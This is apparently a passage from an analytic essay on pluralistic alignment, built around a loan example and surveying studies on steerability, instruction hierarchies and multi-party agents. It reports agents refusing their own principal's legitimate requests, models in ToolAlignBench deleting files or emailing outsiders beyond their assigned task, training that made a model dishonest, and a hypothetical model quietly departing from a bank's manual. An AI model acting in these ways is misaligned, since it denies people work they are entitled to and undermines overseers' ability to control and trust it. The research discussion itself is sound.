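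Suppose the online lender approves 40% of a batch of files. A model approves 60% without instructions and 10% when told to be cautious. If distance is the difference in approval rates, the gain is $0.20 - 0.30 = -0.10$. The model's approval rate changed by 50 points but ended up further from the lender's. In the bank study, Grok overcorrected, and its approval rate moved by 62 points but ended up only 3 points closer to the 70% in its feedback.

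Approval rates are a crude measure, because a model can approve the right number of people and still choose the wrong ones. The share of files on which the model and lender disagree would be a better measure, and the cosine distance between their weights would show whether the model had adopted the lender's priorities. A lender should also check how far the model remains from its norm, since a model can improve a great deal and still be far away.

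Wu and Bodhwani add that an improvement should hold when the instruction is reworded, leave the model's other abilities intact, and barely change its answers to questions on which the groups agree. A lender can easily check the last condition. Both lenders approve a customer with a clean record and ten years in the job. If the model starts refusing such customers when it switches to the online lender's policy, it is exaggerating that policy.

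By this standard, the 39.1 points in the experiment with past cases measure movement. COPAL comes closer to measuring fidelity, because Liu and colleagues decided what a correct reply should contain before they judged any replies.

### How training can make a model harder to steer

A model's training affects how well it can adopt a norm, however clearly an organisation conveys the norm. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement about values and then asked them to take the other side. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, covering six dimensions of cultural difference, such as whether to favour the individual or the group. They trained twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one for each side of each dimension. They kept all questions about work and family out of the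 training.

As training went on, the researchers tested the copies on new questions. They asked some questions neutrally to find each copy's default answer. In others, they described one side's principle and told the copy to follow it, even if the copy itself would recommend a different answer. They also asked the copies just to identify which answer expressed the principle.

The copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, as intended. But they also became steadily worse at giving the other side's answer on request, even on questions about work and family. This happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with two other common training methods. The decline was greater when training held the model less tightly to its original behaviour. Some copies that no longer picked the other side's answer could still argue for it in their own words, but more training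 weakened that ability too.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish "can't" failures, where a model doesn't recognise which answer the requested perspective calls for, from "won't" failures, where it recognises the answer but doesn't give it. In most failures, the model didn't recognise the answer, and only a small share were refusals.

Dierking and colleagues therefore tried to repair copies of Llama 3.1 that had almost completely lost the ability to adopt the other side. They briefly trained these copies on recognition questions covering both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the copies largely kept their trained defaults. The recognition questions used almost the same wording as the steering instructions, so practice on a similar task may explain part of the gain.

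They also propose a way to keep the default itself from becoming so one-sided. The developer sets a target share $q(s)$ for each perspective $s$, and training penalises departures from it. If ordinary training would produce shares $p(s)$, the best compromise has shares proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). Suppose ordinary training would produce one perspective 98% of the time and the target is 60%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the model produces it about 90% of the time. Dierking and colleagues have yet to test whether this also preserves steerability.

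The experiments were one-sided by design. Commercial models learn from many objectives at once, so these results don't show how much steerability they have lost. But a lender that trains a model on its own past decisions gives it this kind of one-sided signal. If the lender later rewrites its manual, the model may keep applying the old norm. Before relying on the model, the lender should check that it can still follow a different policy.

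### Whether a model is unable or unwilling

The distinction between "can't" and "won't" also matters in the bank study, where guidance changed the models' weights on some cues more than others. Weller and Barkett report that the five models' average share of weight on the current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and on the loan's duration from 0.06 to 0.18. The share on sex and marital status fell from 0.08 to 0.07, although the benchmark's was 0.16. The share on foreign-worker status fell in four of the models and rose in none. Larger shares for some cues leave less for the others, which may explain part of that fall.

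Weller and Barkett note that the models may have refused to copy discrimination, as their safety training was meant to ensure, or may be unable to adopt arbitrary policies at all, and that either would produce the same behaviour. They suggest testing whether the models resist only on protected attributes. The shares fit refusal better, but guidance never raised any model's cosine with the benchmark above 0.21, so the models also failed to adopt most of the rest of the policy.

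The recognition test could help to distinguish unwillingness from misunderstanding. A researcher could give the model a file and the bank's policy, and ask which of two decisions the policy requires. If the model answers incorrectly, it hasn't understood the policy, and the bank can try clearer wording or further training. If it answers correctly but decides the other way when acting for the bank, it is unwilling, and somebody has to judge whether the model or the bank is right.

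### The developer's bounds

Companies that develop models have already made some of these judgments. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules, as well as defaults that users or developers (companies that build products on the model, such as the savings bank) can override. A clause that OpenAI uses in its own tests requires the model to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority.

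The bank can therefore replace OpenAI's defaults with its own lending criteria, but it can't switch off a root-level rule. If a customer tells the bank's chatbot to ignore those criteria, the chatbot should keep applying them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this order of authority in their summary of the 18 August 2026 update, which mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits.

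Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, the organisations that deploy Claude adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further where those organisations allow it.

These arrangements let a lender decide most of its own norm, since no developer is likely to care how much seven months in a job should count. But the lender's norm always operates within another organisation's norm, and the published rules may not include every limit. If safety training did cause the resistance in the bank study, a lender could discover that limit only by measuring the model's weights.

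### Who decides that a norm is illegitimate

Weller and Barkett argue that a model should adopt legitimate policies and resist illegitimate ones, and that such a model would be safer and more useful than one that always complies or never does. This approach requires someone to decide which policies are legitimate.

Where the law is clear, legislators and courts have the best claim to set the norm. But they can't settle everything in advance, and one model may serve lenders in dozens of countries with different laws. The model's developer can set limits that apply everywhere, but a limit strict enough for one country may forbid a lawful practice in another. The lender knows its business best but also profits from the policy.

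Leaving the matter to the model is risky, particularly if the model departs from an organisation's norm without disclosing it. Suppose the savings bank's manual lawfully considers age because some loans would run well into retirement. A model that quietly gives age less weight than the manual requires applies a policy that nobody at the bank chose. The bank may also tell its regulator, in good faith, that it follows the manual. If the manual is discriminatory, the model's undisclosed departure protects some applicants but hides the problem from the people who could correct it.

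A model that openly declines to apply a rule is better in both cases. The bank's compliance office can then review the rule and either change it or show that it is lawful. Developers should publish the few rules that no customer can override, so that lenders know them before building a system around the model. Disputes about everything else belong with the bank, its regulator and the courts, which can hear the people affected and have to give reasons.

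### A benchmark for organisational steerability

Weller and Barkett propose a benchmark that would pair documented policies from real institutions with decisions the model has not seen. The benchmark would give the model a policy in words and score how faithfully its decisions follow that policy. They think reliable steering matters more in credit than in the court's cases, because Article 6 provides roughly one public standard while lenders' policies vary widely.

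An institution's decisions often depart from its documented policy, as the Scottish doctors' prescriptions did from their guidelines. If the benchmark scored models against those decisions, a model that followed the policy perfectly would lose marks wherever staff had not followed it. The benchmark's builders would have to choose decisions that the institution had confirmed as correct applications of its policy, or have specialists apply the policy afresh.

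The models must also be competent at the underlying task. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that their five models performed close to chance on the credit files, so some of the models' apparent resistance to steering may reflect a hard task. They call for tests in which models do well on their own and still resist a stated policy.

Testing a model on the same files under two institutions' policies would reveal more than testing one policy at a time. With the savings bank's and the online lender's manuals, for example, the model's answers should differ on the applicant with the new job and agree on the customer who has been in her job for ten years. This test would catch both a model that ignores the policy and one that exaggerates it.

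Scoring whether a model refuses illegitimate policies is harder, because the benchmark's builders have to label some policies illegitimate, and their labels become part of the target. They could limit this section of the benchmark to policies that a court or regulator has already ruled unlawful. They could also report its score separately, because a combined score would not show whether a model had failed to follow a lawful policy or had followed an unlawful one.

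### Whether a rule for assigning norms is still a single target

A defender of single-target alignment can reply that a steerable model still has one target, which is to follow the savings bank's norm when working for the savings bank and the online lender's norm when working for the online lender. This rule assigns a correct decision to every combination of organisation and file, and any other decision is an error.

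This description is correct, and it has a practical advantage because an evaluator can say when the model is wrong. But any consistent behaviour fits some rule of this kind, even that of a model that switches norms depending on the day of the week. An organisation therefore can't tell whether a model's target is the right one from the fact that it has a single target. Single-target alignment depends on the stronger claim that the target can be taken as given.

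Someone has to decide which norms are admissible, how the model recognises whose norm applies, and who may change these decisions. Dierking and colleagues note that if models were perfectly steerable, many problems of alignment would reduce to supplying the right context. For a model specification, that would mean identifying which of its rules applies. Better steering therefore makes the choice of context more important, because the model will follow whatever context it is given.

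OpenAI's order of authority is a rule of this kind. It settles many conflicts in advance, and a bank can reasonably accept it as a condition of using the model. But the bank's applicants did not choose the model's supplier and had no say in the rule. The dispute about whose norm should count has moved from individual decisions to the drafting of the rule, where fewer people take part.

The rule must also cover decisions that belong to more than one context. If the savings bank and the online lender jointly finance a loan, "follow the norm of the lender you work for" gives two answers. The same problem arises inside the savings bank when the branch and the risk department both instruct the model about one applicant. A perfectly steerable model could apply either norm faithfully, but it would still need a way to choose between them.

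## Several parties with a stake in the same decision

A model that can adopt any norm on request still has to give one answer per application, and that answer binds people who would have judged the application differently. For example, the applicant with seven months in her job asks the online lender for €10,000 over four years. Under the lender's norm, the new job counts heavily against her. She thinks it should count in her favour because it pays more than her last one. The regulator wants to know whether the lender has checked that she can afford the instalments and can explain a refusal accurately. The lender could get three different answers by running the model under each norm, but it can send her only one decision.

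### Weights, precedence and access

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They observe that developers train most models to serve one user at a time. The interfaces they examined put messages from several people into a single user's turn, with a name before each message.

In their formulation, each party $i$ is a principal with its own utility $U_i$, and the model chooses the action $a$ that maximises

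$$w_1U_1(a) + w_2U_2(a) + \dots + w_NU_N(a)$$

from a set of permitted actions. The $w$'s are priorities that someone outside the model has fixed. Two kinds of rule determine which actions are permitted. Under a precedence rule, the model may not satisfy a lower-ranking party's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one. Under an access rule, it may reveal a party's private information only to those whom the policy authorises.

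With invented utilities, the loan might look like this:

| | Lender | Regulator | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Smaller loan | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Refusal | 5 | 9 | 0 |

With equal priorities, the smaller loan wins with 18 points, against 16 for the full loan and 14 for refusal. If the applicant counts double, the full loan wins with 26. If she doesn't count at all, refusal wins with 14. Each answer maximises a weighted sum of the same utilities, so the outcome depends on the priorities chosen.

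A large enough weight on another party's rating can also outweigh the regulator's. When the applicant counts double, the model makes the full loan even though the regulator rates it 2 out of 10. A legal duty shouldn't be outweighed this way. If the law requires the lender to assess the applicant's expenses first, that duty belongs among the precedence rules. Both loans are then excluded from the permitted set until she sends her bank statements, whatever the weights are.

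Access rules can conflict with a duty to explain decisions. A lender may want to keep its cut-off secret so that applicants can't tailor their files to it, while the regulator requires the lender to give applicants an honest reason for refusing them. If the designer doesn't specify whether the access rules or the duty to explain takes priority, the model has to resolve the conflict itself.

### How well models follow a given order of priority

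Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 models on three tasks.

In the first, several colleagues of different rank give the model conflicting instructions. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to model development while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model must choose which instructions to follow and then carry them out. The $F_1$ score for its choices falls when it accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. If a model should accept four instructions but accepts five, three of them correctly, it scores $2 \times 3/(5+4) = 0.67$.

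In the second task, the model controls access to confidential data, such as a salary database. One score measures whether it keeps the data from unauthorised people, some of whom falsely claim to have permission, and another measures whether it still helps authorised people. In the third task, the model schedules a meeting for people who reveal their availability gradually.

Selected results, in percent:

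| Model | Picking instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
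| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, had the best average, at 90.5. Some of the companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date.

The two middle columns on data matter most for a lender. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed anything it shouldn't, but it often failed to answer people who had a right to the information. If an examiner from the regulator asked it for approval rates by nationality, it might well refuse her as it would an impostor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred in the other direction, by disclosing information it shouldn't have.

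Conflict also made models worse at carrying out instructions they had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the users' instructions were compatible to 86.8% when they clashed, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. Confidentiality weakened as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5 protected data 99.7% of the time in the first round and 91.1% by the tenth. A lender that tests its assistant with single questions would therefore miss most of its leaks.

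Muses-Bench tests whether an assistant follows an order of priority set by the benchmark's designers. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights and rules in all three tasks and left for future work how to combine preferences when the weights are unsettled. They also warn that their hierarchy is a parameter of the benchmark, not a recommendation. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

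The loan shows why a hierarchy is hard to write down. Each simulated user in Muses-Bench has an authority level from 1 to 10, but the ranking of the three parties to the loan depends on the question. The regulator outranks the lender on whether to check expenses and has no say over the interest rate. The lender outranks the applicant on how much a new job counts, but needs a lawful basis to use her medical bills. Even if a model scored perfectly on the benchmark, somebody would still have to work out who has authority over which question.

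### Loyalty to one of the parties

Many companies avoid the question by having the agent work for only one party. The online lender's agent then acts for the lender while chatting with the applicant. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied how well models stay loyal in that position.

Suppose the lender tells its agent to offer 9% interest and, if necessary, to go down to 7.5% without revealing that limit. The agent fails the lender if it tells the applicant about the 7.5%, or if it concedes as soon as she threatens to go elsewhere. It also fails if it refuses the lender's own credit officer a summary of the case on grounds of confidentiality. Li and Shi included this last kind of failure so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

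They tested 13 models in 36 situations, under three prompts and with five repetitions. Other language models played the counterparty and judged the results. Nine of the 13 failed their principal in 5.5% to 19.5% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46.0%, GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. The last three rarely leaked anything and failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests. The judges flagged such refusals in 67% of these three models' runs, compared with 14% for the nine better models.

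A prompt that told models to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger did not help the three models that refused too much, and sometimes made them worse. It also led models to mistake their own principal for the stranger. Labelling each message with the reader's role reduced this mistake from 9 of 12 test runs to 3 of 12.

Li and Shi conclude that leaking and refusing too much trade off against each other, probably for structural reasons, since none of the training methods they tried avoided the trade-off. Their figures leave room for doubt, because the failure rate counts both kinds of error and varied several-fold among the nine better models, so some models seem to do better on both at once. Most of the failed attempts to avoid the trade-off also involved small models with 8 billion parameters. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind, and so has a commercial interest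 in the problem, though the result does not make the product look good.

Li and Shi cite a finding from Anthropic that is more worrying for the applicant. The company trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this contributed to dishonesty. It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at bargaining. If this pattern holds generally, a lender that wants a tougher negotiator may get one that misleads its customers.

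The benchmark scores an agent mostly from its principal's point of view, which suits a used-car sale. A loan is different because European law requires the lender to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest. The agent may keep quiet about the 7.5%, but it must not treat the borrower's statement that she can't afford the instalments as a bargaining tactic. An agent trained to regard her as an adversarial stranger might do that.

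### An employer's instructions and a public duty

The lender and the regulator can also conflict without the applicant knowing. Suppose the lender uses a model to summarise and file internal documents, and one of them is a memo telling staff to mark down applicants with foreign names. The model could file the memo as instructed, delete it, alert the compliance office, or email the regulator.

In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested 12 mostly small models in this kind of situation. They wrote 128 scenarios in 16 fields, from finance to aviation safety. Half of the scenarios included documents that revealed wrongdoing, and the rest had similar-looking but innocent ones. The models' task was to keep internal logs, but they also had tools for sending email and for exporting, changing or deleting files.

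Some models almost never went beyond the assigned task, while others did so in nearly half or more of their runs. The models contacted outsiders such as regulators and journalists more often when the documents showed wrongdoing, but several also took drastic steps when the documents showed none. Removing the safety training from four of the models sharply reduced outside contact in some and had mixed effects on everything else.

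Keluskar and colleagues argue that organisations must be able to predict whether a model will obey its employer or report wrongdoing, but do not say that it should always do one or the other. Predictability is a reasonable minimum, but the benchmark's overall failure rate doesn't measure it well. The rate counts emailing the regulator and deleting the evidence as the same kind of misalignment, although the first serves the public and the second harms it. The system prompt also told the models to decide for themselves when and how to use their tools. The documents were labelled "strictly confidential", and the paper's sample document also forbids disclosing its findings externally, but the system prompt contained no such ban. Some of the models may therefore not have treated the documents' restrictions as instructions to them.

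The lender can remove that ambiguity by telling the model, in the system prompt, to send anything suspicious only to a named person in the compliance office. Staff who know the law can then decide whether it obliges the lender to report, and a false alarm takes an hour of someone's time instead of triggering an investigation. This only works if the compliance office is honest. If it took part in the wrongdoing, the regulator needs a channel that the lender doesn't control, such as audits of the model's logs.

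### Presenting the range of positions

A model that follows Overton pluralism would set out the positions on the loan and leave the decision to a credit officer. These would include the applicant's argument that she changed jobs for better pay, which the officer might otherwise never hear. This would be particularly useful when a refused applicant asks for a person to review an automated decision, as European rules allow, because the reviewer would see more than the lender's side.

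Current models still cover the range of human views poorly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used an adjusted version of OP-Bench, a benchmark that measures how much of that range an answer represents. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, when explicitly asked for several perspectives. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 with prompting alone and 0.428 after training.

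Their training method compares each answer with a list of reference perspectives and rewards the model for each one the answer covers. It also gives a smaller reward for including perspectives that differ from one another. Without that second reward, the model learned to write longer and longer answers, which would not suit a busy credit officer, because more text has more chances of matching something on the list.

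OP-Bench covers social and political opinions, so a model might do better or worse at covering the positions on a loan. The model would also need a list of those positions to learn from. Fu and colleagues trained on a dataset of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. An equivalent for lending would have to include applicants' views as well as lenders', because a model trained on a list taken from credit manuals will cover only the views of the people who write them.

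Even complete coverage would leave two problems. First, the officer is not free to adopt every position. If the expenses assessment is missing, "lend now" is unlawful, and a brief that presents it as one reasonable view among several is misleading. Second, she still has to decide, and she will do so under her own norm or the lender's. The regulator and the applicant will have no more say than before, except that she will have read their arguments.

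### Drawing the norm by lot

Distributional pluralism does produce a decision. The lender could find out how much support each norm has and have the model apply each one to a matching share of applications.

Individual applicants would fare worse. Suppose the model copies loan officers who split 50%, 30% and 20% between a full loan, a smaller one and a refusal. Two applicants with identical files get the same answer with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, and different answers 62% of the time. Applicants who don't get the full loan would have reason to apply again, because three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one full loan. The lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that the draw selected the stricter norm, but would struggle to explain the refusal in terms of the applicant's finances.

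Lotteries are sometimes fair. If a charity has money for 100 grants and 300 people have equally good claims, drawing lots treats them all alike. But the parties to the loan disagree about whether this applicant meets the standard, and a draw doesn't make her any more or less able to repay. The lender could draw one norm each year and apply it to everyone. Similar applicants would then be treated alike within the year, but the lender would be back to a single norm, picked at random.

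A model can also predict the overall split correctly while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second still gets the overall figure of 50% right, although it is 60 points off for each group. In the lender's case, the groups might be branch staff and risk officers, and the option might be accepting seven months in a job. A model could match the staff as a whole while attributing the branches' leniency to the risk department.

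Distributions are more useful for choosing which cases a person should decide. If a reliable model predicts that 97% of qualified officers would approve an application, the lender can approve it automatically, but if the predicted split is 55 to 45, a person should probably review it.

### An agent for each party

The applicant, the lender and the regulator could each have an agent, and the agents could work out the decision between them. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) designed a protocol, or common set of rules for messages, for agents that answer to different principals. They point out that the most widely used agent protocols assume a single principal, meaning one person or organisation in charge of everything. That principal can rule on any disagreement, but nobody has the authority to do so when there are several independent principals.

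Under MPAC, an agent announces its plan before acting. A coordinating program checks whether the plan overlaps with anyone else's and, if so, issues a report that names the parties and the type of conflict. Each agent can accept or dispute the other's position. If they can't agree, one of them can escalate the matter to an arbiter the parties chose in advance. If no ruling arrives in time, the coordinating program blocks further changes to the disputed matter.

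In the loan example, the lender's agent might announce that it is refusing the loan because of the applicant's new job. The applicant's agent disputes this and offers her permanent contract as evidence. The regulator's agent reports that the file contains no expenses assessment. The applicant's and regulator's agents have both supplied facts that the lender lacked, and the dispute may end there.

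When the parties can't agree, the outcome depends on the rule for deadlock. Freezing a shared document is fairly neutral, since neither author can overwrite the other. But freezing a loan application favours a lender that wants to refuse, because the applicant leaves without the money. Such a lender could dispute every point until time ran out. The rule therefore needs either a default outcome that doesn't reward stalling or an arbiter who decides quickly, such as a financial ombudsman. The arbiter will apply a norm of its own, which the parties have to agree on beforehand.

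The evidence for MPAC concerns speed. In one run, three agents reviewing software took 27 seconds under the protocol and 132 seconds when they took turns with a person mediating. Qian and colleagues say a single run can't establish how much time the protocol usually saves. They also didn't measure whether the agents reached fair settlements. In another demonstration, two agents with different jobs agreed to let an urgent security repair go first, but both were versions of Claude, so their agreement is less impressive than one between rivals' agents would be.

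The protocol also assumes an honest coordinator, but in lending the obvious coordinator is the lender, which has a stake in the decision. Giving everyone an agent does not make their chances equal, because an applicant with a free agent would face one that the lender had paid to make as good as possible.

### Standards that all parties could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start before any application arrives. They argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that stakeholders should negotiate the standards for each system's role, and that developers should then align the system with those standards. They call this approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that grounds rules in agreement. On this view, developers should be able to justify a standard to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject.

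A standard might let the lender's system count a short time in a job against an applicant, as long as she is allowed to rebut it with a permanent contract or a record of steady work. The lender keeps a cue it considers useful, the applicant can answer it, and the regulator can check that the lender considered her answer. The three parties don't have to agree on how bad a default is, or on the kind of single ranking of outcomes that the impossibility results rule out.

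Negotiators can create new options as well as choose among existing ones, as the invented utilities show. Compared with a refusal, the smaller loan leaves the lender 1 point better off and the applicant 5 points better off, but the regulator 2 points worse off. A weighted sum with equal priorities would rank the loan above a refusal despite the regulator's loss. Negotiators could instead add a condition to the loan, such as a pause in payments if the applicant loses her job. If that raises the regulator's utility from 7 to 10 and lowers the lender's from 6 to 5.5, all three prefer the loan to a refusal.

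Stakeholders may fail to agree, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several answers to this problem. Developers can align a system with the norms that stakeholders would agree on if they negotiated, without holding actual talks. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own system and lose only the gains from cooperation. Where it does affect them, disagreement is more dangerous, but the parties still have reason to negotiate at least minimal safety standards. People should also find it easier to agree on norms than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences, so disagreement is a bigger problem for methods that combine preferences.

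Separate systems are no use for the loan, because one decision binds everybody. Minimal standards would probably ban lending without an expenses check, a rule all three parties can accept, but they would not settle how much seven months in a job should count.

Hypothetical agreement can answer that question, but somebody has to judge what the parties would have agreed to. If the lender's developer judges, the applicant's consent is the developer's guess. The terms she would accept also depend on her alternatives. If she needs the money to keep her flat, she would accept terms that she would reject if another lender had made an offer, and it seems wrong for a standard to be harsher because the people it covers are desperate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that agreements count only if they are fair. They mention requiring a fair starting position or, more strictly, terms that reasonable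 people could justify to one another, but they don't settle on either.

Real negotiation is more convincing, but individual applicants can't take part in it. Consumer organisations and legislatures can act for them, and the EU's consumer credit rules are arguably a standard negotiated in this way. Those rules leave lenders considerable discretion because the negotiators could not agree on everything or foresee every case. The contractualist proposal is therefore strongest as a way of setting limits and procedures, within which the lender still has to choose a norm.

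### Alignment as continuing governance

If parties can settle only part of the matter in advance, someone has to keep settling the rest. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is this continuing work. On this view, a system can only be aligned enough for certain people, with certain trade-offs, and institutions have to keep deciding what counts as enough.

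LaCroix starts from the economics of delegation, where an agent can fail a principal because their goals differ or because the principal can't see what the agent knows and does. From this come three axes along which an AI system can be misaligned:

| Axis | How the loan decision could go wrong | Institutions that can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The system predicts late payments, when the aim was to avoid unaffordable debt | Regulators, standards bodies, review boards, liability law |
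| Information | Nobody outside the lender can tell how much the new job counted | Audits, transparency rules, incident reports, independent evaluators |
| Principals | The lender and the regulator set the criteria without hearing from applicants | Public consultation, representation of affected groups, participatory design |

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another and can even set it back. If applicants' representatives join the negotiations, they may add criteria that make the system's objective harder to specify. One problem can also worsen another. In predictive policing, LaCroix's main example, developers use arrest records as a stand-in for crime. Police then patrol where past arrests were made and make more arrests there, which confirms the prediction.

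The axes explain why a fair procedure is not enough. LaCroix considers Gabriel and Keeling's view that people who disagree about values can still agree on a fair process for choosing them. Such a process helps settle whose interests count. But even if the online lender, the regulator and a consumer group agreed on every criterion, the system could still use a poor proxy for affordability, and perhaps none of them could detect it. The parties with more expertise would also have had more influence on the process.

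Designers can first use the axes to diagnose complaints. Suppose applicants with new jobs complain about refusals. If the cue doesn't predict repayment, the objective is at fault and the lender should refit the model. If the cue does predict repayment but the refusal letters give vague reasons, the lender may only need to explain its decisions better. If the cue is accurate and the letters are clear, the applicants are disputing the norm itself. More data won't resolve that dispute, so the lender needs a forum where applicants can challenge the norm.

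LaCroix's account also gives a reason to prefer narrow systems, since it predicts that alignment becomes harder as a system covers more tasks, is used in more settings and affects more kinds of people. A lender, for example, can use one system to estimate affordability and a separate assistant to sell loans and answer complaints. Each would have fewer parties to satisfy and a goal that is easier to check.

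A measure of misalignment can take too much work to build into a system and still be good enough to check it. For example, three specialists could spend a day on each of 50 files and find out how often the lender's model departs from their considered judgment. The lender couldn't do that for every application, and the specialists might disagree, but it would still learn a lot. This is a reason to doubt LaCroix's claim that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is when its objective is complex enough. LaCroix argues that anyone with a reliable measure could use it to build a better objective and remove the misalignment. If the claim were true, the designer's job would be nearly hopeless.

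The axes are less useful for resolving the conflict itself. They lead the designer to ask whose interests count, and LaCroix lists institutions that could answer but gives no rule for when the applicant's claim should outweigh the lender's. Someone with authority has to answer "Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". For this loan, the regulator decides on affordability, the lender decides on price and risk, and a court or ombudsman decides when the applicant appeals.

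A designer can prepare for those rulings. The system's records should show who set each weight and cut-off, on what evidence, and when they will review it. The letter to the applicant should state which cue counted against her and where she can contest it. If she wins an appeal, the ruling has to reach whoever maintains the norm, or the lender will refuse the next applicant who has a new job on the same grounds.
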